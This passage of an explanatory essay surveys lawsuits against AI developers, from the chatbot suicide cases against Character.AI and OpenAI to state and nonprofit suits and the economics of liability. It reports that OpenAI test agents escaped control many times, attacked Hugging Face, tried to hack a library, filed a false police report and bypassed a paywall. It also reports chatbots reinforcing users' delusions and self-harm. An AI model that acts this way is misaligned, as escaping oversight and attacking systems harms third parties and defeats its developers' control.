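| Four nonprofits' suit against five developers | 12 November 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe | Awaiting a ruling |
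| California's suit against OpenAI | 15 November 2026 | Cyberattacks by escaped agents | Awaiting a ruling |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, grew attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked.

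The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would entitle her to a remedy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, but let most of the case proceed, including the claims for strict product liability and negligence.

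Character Technologies had argued that its chatbot was a service. Conway treated it as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). She did not treat the ideas and expressions in the conversations as a product. Garcia could therefore challenge the app's lack of age checks more easily than any sentence a character had written.

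Conway also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the defective app. This part of the ruling may matter most to frontier developers, because many other companies build apps on their models.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the company appeal immediately. The parties settled in January 2026, along with families who had brought similar cases in other states, and did not disclose the terms. So no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to follow or ignore.

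### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California teenager, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025, aged 16. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Raine and Raine, 2025) makes seven claims. Four of them allege a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims protect the parents if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in its court filings, according to the National Law Review.

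The parents' best-known allegation is that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch ahead of Google. Jurors might well find this careless, but the parents would still have to prove that longer testing would have made a difference.

Another allegation avoids much of that difficulty. The parents say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI could already block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI already had the precaution it is accused of omitting, and using it would have been cheap.

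In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide before Adam died. The allegation would help them seek punitive damages.

In its answer, filed in November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It said its terms forbid people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. It also said that Adam had been having suicidal thoughts for years, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

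The argument about the terms seems weak, since any chatbot company should expect some distressed teenagers to break them. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious problem for his parents, because they must prove that ChatGPT made a difference. The 100 referrals could help either side, since they show that OpenAI had installed a safeguard but also that the software had repeatedly detected the danger.

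On 6 November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI. Two groups brought the cases, one of which employs Batt and Dinçer, whose *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) summarises the claims. Four cases concern people who died, aged 17, 23, 26 and 48. In one, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

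All four families also rely on *negligence per se*, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) explains. Under this doctrine, breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness, so jurors need not decide what a reasonable developer would have done. The families cite a California law against deliberately helping or encouraging someone to commit suicide. They will have trouble proving that any help or encouragement was deliberate, because OpenAI's staff did not intend anyone to die and courts have not decided whether a model can intend anything.

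*First County Bank v. OpenAI* concerns the death of a bystander, Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank, which administers her estate, alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. OpenAI may argue that it owed Adams no duty or that her son's crime was unforeseeable, but it can't argue that she ignored a warning or broke its terms of service.

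OpenAI has already made a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence depends heavily on what the gunman told ChatGPT. If he described his plan, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it could not have known, though it could still argue that it had no duty to act on what its software received.

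In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve of the California cases, including *Raine*, *First County Bank* and the seven from November. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, but one judge handles the issues they share, such as discovery. OpenAI supported the plan. The Raines and the bank opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. That may help explain the opposition, since the Raines had sued months before anyone else. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that the objections came from one plaintiffs' lawyer.

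New cases have kept arriving. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Two defences that could end a case early

Section 230 has ended many suits against websites before discovery began. Under this 1996 law, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger on a forum encourages a teenager to hurt himself, the teenager can generally sue the stranger but not the forum.

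A chatbot composes its own replies, so its developer looks more like a stranger posting on a forum than like the forum itself. The developer could answer that the model learned from other people's writing and is responding to the user's words. That argument might work for a chatbot that repeats a web page, but it is weak for one that discusses a teenager's plans with him. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect text written by AI, but the Court has not ruled on the question. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

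Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men died in a high-speed crash shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The Ninth Circuit let two of the families sue because their claims concerned the filter, not anything a user had posted.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. It limits both censorship and damages for speech, and it protects the right to hear speech as well as to speak. In *Garcia*, the company argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She ruled early in the case and could have revisited the question later.

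Courts reached different results in older cases. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

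Unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot responds to one person's circumstances, much as a friend would. Free speech law does not fully protect what a friend says. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. If a person can go to prison for such words, it would be odd if the Constitution stopped courts from making a company pay damages when its software produces them.

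The distinction between design and content may be hard to maintain. An age check is separate from what a chatbot writes. But most of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI also complain that ChatGPT was too agreeable, and a judge can't assess that without reading what it wrote and deciding what it should have written instead. A judge who applied Conway's distinction strictly might accept the claim about age checks and reject the one about agreeableness, even though agreeableness is closer to the alleged cause of the harm.

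Neither defence would help OpenAI much in a case about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the attack did not come from anyone outside the company and breaking into a computer is not usually protected speech.

### The social media trials

The closest precedents for these design claims are lawsuits over social media. Since 2022 thousands of families, schools and states have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, arguing that features such as endless scrolling addict teenagers and damage their mental health. Like OpenAI, the companies said that they provided a service and that the law protected them from claims about content.

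The first verdicts came in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In a separate case brought by New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer protection law.

In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial and resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Meta also promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. These promises did not bind its competitors, so Meta promptly urged them to adopt similar measures.

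Meta takes in $6 million about every 15 minutes, so one verdict of that size doesn't threaten it. The settlement cost about a month's revenue. The danger to a company comes from the number of cases. Early trials, called bellwethers, give both sides a rough idea of what the remaining claims are worth, and after a few losses, settling thousands of cases can look cheaper than taking them to trial.

Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have some advantages. OpenAI's product generated the words they complain about, whereas Meta mostly displayed other people's posts. Chatbot conversations also usually leave a complete record, so jurors can read the chatbot's exact words from before the injury.

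Causation will be just as contentious. Before another round of bellwether trials, the social media companies and the teenagers argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence helps a company suggest that something else caused the harm, as does OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

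Institutions have had less success than teenagers in the California courts. In November 2026 a state appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over their students' mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A hospital or school that sues over the money it spends dealing with chatbots' effects on other people might have the same problem.

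Litigation is also slow. In the social media cases, about four years passed between the first suits and the first verdicts. At that pace, the Raines' suit against OpenAI would not reach a jury until 2029, and by then OpenAI would have replaced the model in the case many times.

### Why the states have an easier case

States can sue under their consumer protection laws without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. They mainly have to show that OpenAI misled the public about its product. A developer's reassurances are useful to the state in such a case. If the developer has also published warnings, which are useful to plaintiffs in injury cases, the state can show the jury the contrast.

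Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The case went to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Two weeks later Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes how much the state wants:

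- OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails.
- It would have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.
- ChatGPT would have to stop prolonging conversations to keep people engaged, and the state also objects to its use of first-person language.

Florida's lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders had endorsed the request themselves: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But asking for a law that slows the whole industry is different from asking a judge in Highlands County to restrain one company.

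On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of an article in the newsletter Platformer. The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and wants rules that apply to the whole industry.

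These suits go beyond child safety to include complaints about "cyberhacking agents", according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of the states want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That remedy seems to have little to do with a complaint about what OpenAI told customers in Idaho.

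California's suit is better matched to the remedy it seeks. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office argues that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and broke its own policies.

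The office also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. That conflicts with OpenAI's earlier public account, in which its own security team discovered the unusual activity. A private victim would want to know which account is true, because the answer bears directly on how well OpenAI was monitoring its tests. So far the state has had trouble finding out, and complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

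The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on what a court counts as a violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 escapes, the maximum would be $200,000. But it might count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted the company's individual communications as violations. An order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests agents would probably matter more than either sum.

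### Did the suits make the products safer?

Both companies changed their products soon after grieving parents sued them. Character Technologies announced new safety features on the day Garcia filed her complaint. In November 2025 it barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI published a post about planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls about a month later. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter limits.

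The timing suggests that the suits had some effect, particularly on the parental controls, but many others were also pressing the companies at the time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and the following month California passed a law about them. Character Technologies attributed its ban on open-ended chats partly to questions from regulators and news reports.

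OpenAI also had some of its protections before the Raines sued. It introduced reminders to take a break, which it now lists among its safeguards, about three weeks before the suit. In April 2025, it withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users complained, without a lawsuit.

The suits also added to the other pressures on the companies. Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified to the Senate in September 2025, and their cases were a large part of why reporters and politicians were paying attention. The suits seem to have worked mainly through publicity, long before any court could have made the companies pay.

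Nearly all these changes protect teenagers or people in distress, and do nothing to contain a hacking agent or stop someone from stealing a model. The one possible exception is a much larger change at OpenAI, which said it paused training of its most capable models after Florida asked for its injunction. OpenAI said it would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

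If Florida's motion caused the pause, it has had more effect on frontier AI than all other cases combined. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. It was investigating break-ins by its own agents, and Altman had recently endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the motion caused the pause.

### Can anyone sue before a disaster?

A negligence claim needs an injury, so it can't help someone who believes that a model will cause a catastrophe next year. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits tried a different approach by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They are seeking to block further frontier development, not to win money, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

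Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the requested order would specifically cover more capable systems, and would also bar AI systems from directing research into such systems or conducting it on their own.

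The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so plaintiffs can use this statute to enforce many others. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
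3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is the easiest of these practices to connect to an existing law, though anti-hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly. No California statute forbids a company to build superintelligence. For the practices other than hacking, the nonprofits need a broader theory, so they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of a whole community.

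The companies will probably begin by arguing that the nonprofits lack standing to sue. Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law. That year, voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, so fear of extinction isn't enough.

The nonprofits' best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' organisation said it had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on patient referrals. The California Supreme Court held that diverting staff to such work could count as losing money or property, as long as the organisation was responding to a threat to its existing mission and not just preparing to sue. A child-safety group that had to rewrite its advice to parents because of a new model could make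 a similar claim. A group that exists to campaign against dangerous AI would find it harder to show that this work diverted staff from their usual duties.

The nonprofits would probably do worse in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about an abortion drug, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose a defendant's actions. California's courts don't have to follow that rule.

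Most of the harm the plaintiffs can point to was done to other people. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, gave the Philadelphia police a false report, and got past a paywall protecting Georgia's vote count data. Hugging Face would be a far better plaintiff than any of the nonprofits, because it lost staff time to an attack and could reasonably ask a judge to prevent another.

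Courts sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a company to close its toxic waste site above an abandoned coal mine and dig up the waste. Experts had testified that the ground was likely to sink and that the chemicals could then escape or explode.

The Illinois judges had expert evidence about how a particular site would fail, while the nonprofits mostly have general forecasts. They quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That is a guess about the whole technology, and a judge would need to know how much of the danger came from each defendant's next model.

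The nonprofits also quote Anthropic telling investors, a few days before it sold shares to the public, that a catastrophe involving AI could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. This quotation may be more useful, because a judge will normally grant an injunction only if money paid afterwards would be an inadequate remedy. If nobody could insure the harm, a developer probably couldn't pay for it either.

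Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to halt a large industry. California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to decide complicated economic policy. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused on this ground to decide how a health insurer should share financial risk with the companies it paid to provide care. How fast the world should develop AI is a much bigger policy question.

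An injunction must also be clear enough for a company to know what would violate it, because the penalty is contempt of court. A ban on "more capable" systems would be very hard to apply. A new model might write better code but give worse medical advice, and a developer can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time per answer. The judge would need to choose a measure and would probably need experts to supervise compliance for years.

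A narrower order would avoid most of these difficulties. A court could require OpenAI to test hacking agents on computers with no route to the internet, or to have staff watch every such test. Engineers would understand the order, and an outside inspector could check whether OpenAI was following it. Judges have plenty of experience telling companies how to stop a known hazard.

California's attorney general is more likely to win an order of this kind than the nonprofits. He does not have to show that the state lost money, and he can sue over a public nuisance without a special injury. The California Supreme Court also made it easier for governments to get temporary injunctions in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a statute expressly allows injunctions and a government will probably prove a violation, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.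 The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. An order to stop all development might cause such harm, but an order to test agents on isolated computers hardly would.

Developers can also be sued for agreeing to slow down. In September 2026, users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A company in that position might welcome an injunction ordering it to slow down, since obeying a court order is not an agreement with a competitor.

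## Would the threat of damages make developers safer?

The threat of damages would probably reduce harms that victims can trace to a developer and that the developer can afford to pay for. The threat is much weaker against catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. It may also discourage developers from looking for dangers, since plaintiffs can use whatever the developers find. Extra damages and compulsory insurance might reduce these problems, but both have serious difficulties.

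### Why paying for harm encourages care

The price of a subscription reflects the developer's costs and what the product is worth to the customer, but not the risk to a stranger whom the model might injure. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that a developer that has to pay for the stranger's injuries has a reason to treat them as its own losses.

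The developer in the earlier example can spend $2 million on a test that prevents $5 million of expected harm. If it never has to pay for accidents, it saves $2 million by skipping the test, but if it always has to pay, skipping the test loses it a net $3 million on average. Negligence law should also lead it to run the test, because it could then defend itself as careful.

Weil favors liability mainly because it doesn't require the government to know which precautions work. A regulator can only require measures that somebody has thought of, but a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to invent better ones, or to wait six months for better tools if it isn't confident that a model is safe.

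Ramakrishnan cites studies in which a lawsuit's harm to a company's reputation deterred it more than the damages did, which fits the quick changes that followed the first chatbot suits. He also expects negligence law to give cautious people inside a company more influence, because a general counsel can tell the chief executive that thorough testing will help in court. Under strict liability the counsel loses that argument, and engineers and salespeople who worry less about risk may make more of the decisions.

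But damages often fall short of the harm. Most victims who lose only money can't recover it in negligence, so the law gives developers little reason to protect them. Liability can also change prices more than behaviour. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to firms that build products on it. The direct effect of making the supplier liable is to encourage spending on safety, but liability also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less to spend. In one version of the model, the supplier passes the cost on in higher fees and nobody invests more in safety than before.

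Weil concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability alone is a poor way to encourage safety research. A developer that discovers how to keep agents under control pays for all of the research, but liability rewards it only for avoiding its own accidents, not for those its competitors avoid by copying the result.

### Does liability reward not looking?

Suppose a developer suspects that its new agent might break into other people's computers. A thorough test could give a future plaintiff proof that the agent could do this and that the company knew. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid learning unwelcome facts about their products, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits gives them another.

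He points out that the same thing has happened with toxic substances. A person who becomes ill after years of exposure to a chemical normally has to prove that it can cause her illness. If nobody has studied the question, she will probably lose. A manufacturer that funds a study may produce evidence against itself, and Margaret Berger, a law professor, explained in 1997 why a company might rationally decide not to. She proposed making companies liable for failing to do the research, even if the plaintiff could not prove that the chemical had caused the illness.

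Regulators partly correct this problem in other industries. The Environmental Protection Agency can order companies to test chemicals, and the federal road safety agency can investigate cars and order recalls. AI developers face much less of this pressure. They also employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so if they don't investigate a danger, it's quite possible that nobody will.

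The need to prove causation can even encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. Victims have more trouble tracing an attack to a downloaded open model than to a developer's own service, so a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to post the weights online. Negligence law, unlike strict liability, also gives the developer a reason not to, because a jury might decide that the open release was itself careless.

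Strict liability would not remove developers' reason to avoid testing either. Plaintiffs could win compensation without evidence of carelessness, but such evidence could still increase their damages. Evidence that the model caused the injury would become more dangerous to the developer, who would have fewer defenses against a plaintiff who had it.

On the other hand, a record of careful testing is a good defence, and OpenAI relied on one in *Raine*. A developer that never looked for a danger may still have to compensate the victim, because courts can hold a manufacturer to what it should have known. But it will be harder to show that the developer consciously disregarded the danger.

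Which of these incentives is stronger probably depends on what the developer expects to find. It should want to know about a fault it could fix in an afternoon. But if the only safe response would be to delay the model for a year, it may prefer not to run the test, even though that is when the public most needs the result.

There is some evidence that the threat of lawsuits discourages record-keeping after accidents. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that after a computer break-in, the lawyers whom insurers supply to oversee the investigation sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case a plaintiff obtains the record. Companies may also involve lawyers early to keep the findings out of discovery. As a result, even insurers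 often don't know which safeguards work. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, see no reason to expect better from AI companies.

Frontier developers still publish system cards, and OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack even though Hugging Face could use it in court. But companies choose what to include in these documents. California's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages suggests that developers may be less open when asked for information they chose not to publish.

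Lawsuits can also uncover dangers. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study which found that investigations by plaintiffs' lawyers had helped start car recalls. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project collected malpractice claims against anaesthetists and looked for common causes. According to Trout and colleagues, the resulting advice helped reduce deaths sharply, and insurance became easier to get. The lawsuits helped make patients safer because somebody collected the claims and published the lessons.

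### Making silence more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would give developers more reason to investigate:

- A developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or at least to take reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk periodically.
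- After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable if it had not hired such people.
- The company and its managers could face similar penalties if it had omitted a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly caused the catastrophe.

An example with invented figures shows how the first proposal could work. A developer learns that its agent has done $10 million of damage, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the victims will trace the damage to it. Disclosing the accident would cost the developer $10 million, while hiding it would cost $2.5 million on average. If the law multiplied damages by four for hidden accidents, the two choices would cost the same, and a larger multiple would make disclosure cheaper. The multiple has to be larger for accidents that are harder to trace.

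The outside investigators would have to be independent, which may be hard to arrange. Former employees of the developers founded many of the leading organisations that test frontier models, and some of these founders probably still own shares in their old companies. Most testers also depend on the developers for access to the models. A developer that could satisfy the law by hiring a friendly auditor might learn very little.

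Personal liability would fall on the people who decide whether to run a test. No executive could pay the damages from a catastrophe, but the prospect of losing a house may be more vivid than that of the company losing a lawsuit. However, personal liability might also lead cautious people to refuse to serve as directors.

A gentler approach is to make reporting safer. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Such a database would help researchers more than victims, who need to know which company injured them. Trout and colleagues would also have insurers demand a structured report on what went wrong before settling a large claim.

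Ramakrishnan doubts that even his proposals would fully overcome the incentives that liability creates. He also wants outsiders to check the developers' work before anyone is hurt.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If a developer worth $5 billion causes $200 billion of harm, it goes bankrupt and most of the victims' losses go uncompensated. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The developer therefore has the same financial reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster as a $5 billion one.

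In Ramakrishnan's example, the chance of the disaster is 2% if the developer does nothing, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
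| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one costs $40 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm to society. But it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, so a developer that cares only about money would stop at the basic regime. Society would benefit from going even further, to the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

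Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law would do better, because a developer that has been careful enough owes no damages even after a disaster. Suppose the developer is sure that a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, but not the basic one. The advanced regime then costs it $50 million in total, and the basic regime costs $60 million including the expected loss, so it chooses the advanced one. If it isn't sure how the jury would decide, it needs at least a 60% chance of winning for the advanced regime to be worth the cost.

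He thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but by his own figures the incentive is too small. The comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one, and the developer could save at most $50 million by escaping liability altogether. A court that demanded the comprehensive regime would be right about what was good for society, but its ruling could backfire. The advanced regime would no longer protect the developer from liability, so the developer would return to the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

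The argument works better for richer companies. In another of his examples, a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable option and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer option. Under negligence, choosing the safer option might help it win in court. For a company with $900 billion to lose, every ten percentage points added to its chance of winning would be worth $900 million.

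Few frontier developers have as little as $5 billion. Trout (2025) found in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These companies could pay for most accidents, and even $200 billion of damages would not necessarily bankrupt them. But no company could pay for an engineered pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which caused more than $10 trillion of direct health-related losses in the United States alone, according to Trout and colleagues.

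### The temptation to gamble

Liability can make a company more reckless once it has caused a large accident. Suppose a developer with $5 billion expects to owe $8 billion when the court cases end in a few years. If it takes no big risks before then, its owners will lose their entire stake.

The company could instead rush out a powerful new model. In this invented example, the model has a 30% chance of earning $10 billion, a 10% chance of causing a second accident that does $50 billion of harm, and otherwise earns nothing. If the gamble succeeds, the company can pay its victims and keep $7 billion. If it causes the second accident, the owners are no worse off, because they were going to lose the company anyway. For society as a whole it's a bad bet, because the average loss of $5 billion exceeds the average gain of $3 billion.

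Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan finds it especially worrying in AI because developers are already racing to build systems far more capable than people, and a company in financial trouble might race faster. Negligence law may weaken the temptation a little, because the company is less certain to lose the first case and further recklessness might turn the jury against it. Its executives might also hesitate to protect their own reputations. But a judge deciding who should pay for the first accident normally has no power over what the company builds in the meantime.

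### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, or collect them in full from a company that owes far more than it has. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If an AI system caused an accident that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay for both the harm it caused and the larger risk it took.

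Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident, which the developer can pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which it can't.

1. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 trillion divided by 100,000, or $100 million.
2. Only one such release in a hundred leads to the smaller accident, so that accident has to carry the charge for all hundred. The award needed is $100 million divided by 1%, or $10 billion.
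3. That is 1,000 times the $10 million compensation.

On average, the developer would then pay $100 million per release for the risk of the disaster, which equals the expected harm. It would therefore have the right incentive even though nobody could sue over the disaster itself.

In his AXRP interview, Weil adds that the extra damages should fall mainly on accidents with the same causes as the disaster. An agent that escapes from a test and damages a few companies is a good candidate, because better containment would also reduce the chance of something much worse. A chatbot that gives one customer bad tax advice probably isn't. If developers had to pay extra damages for mistakes like bad tax advice, they would spend their money preventing those instead of the disaster.

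The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the award would be $100 billion, but if it were one in a million, the award would be $1 billion. Weil expects experts for the two sides to disagree and juries to choose roughly between them. He thinks this is good enough as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction, because what matters is the average that developers expect to pay.

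But errors would not cancel out if the company couldn't pay the larger awards. Even the correct award of $10 billion would bankrupt a developer with $5 billion, and half of it would go unpaid. The scheme also needs a smaller accident to come first. A developer would pay nothing in advance if its first accident were the disaster, or if it had prevented only the smaller accidents.

Existing law is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down an award against an insurer of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that punitive damages can seldom reach ten times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, the developer in the example would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of what Weil's theory requires.

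An older case, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more helpful to Weil. In that dispute over oil and gas rights, the Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual loss, and the lead opinion considered the much larger loss that the defendant's scheme could have caused. But the potential victim was the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's $10 billion would be for a risk to such people.

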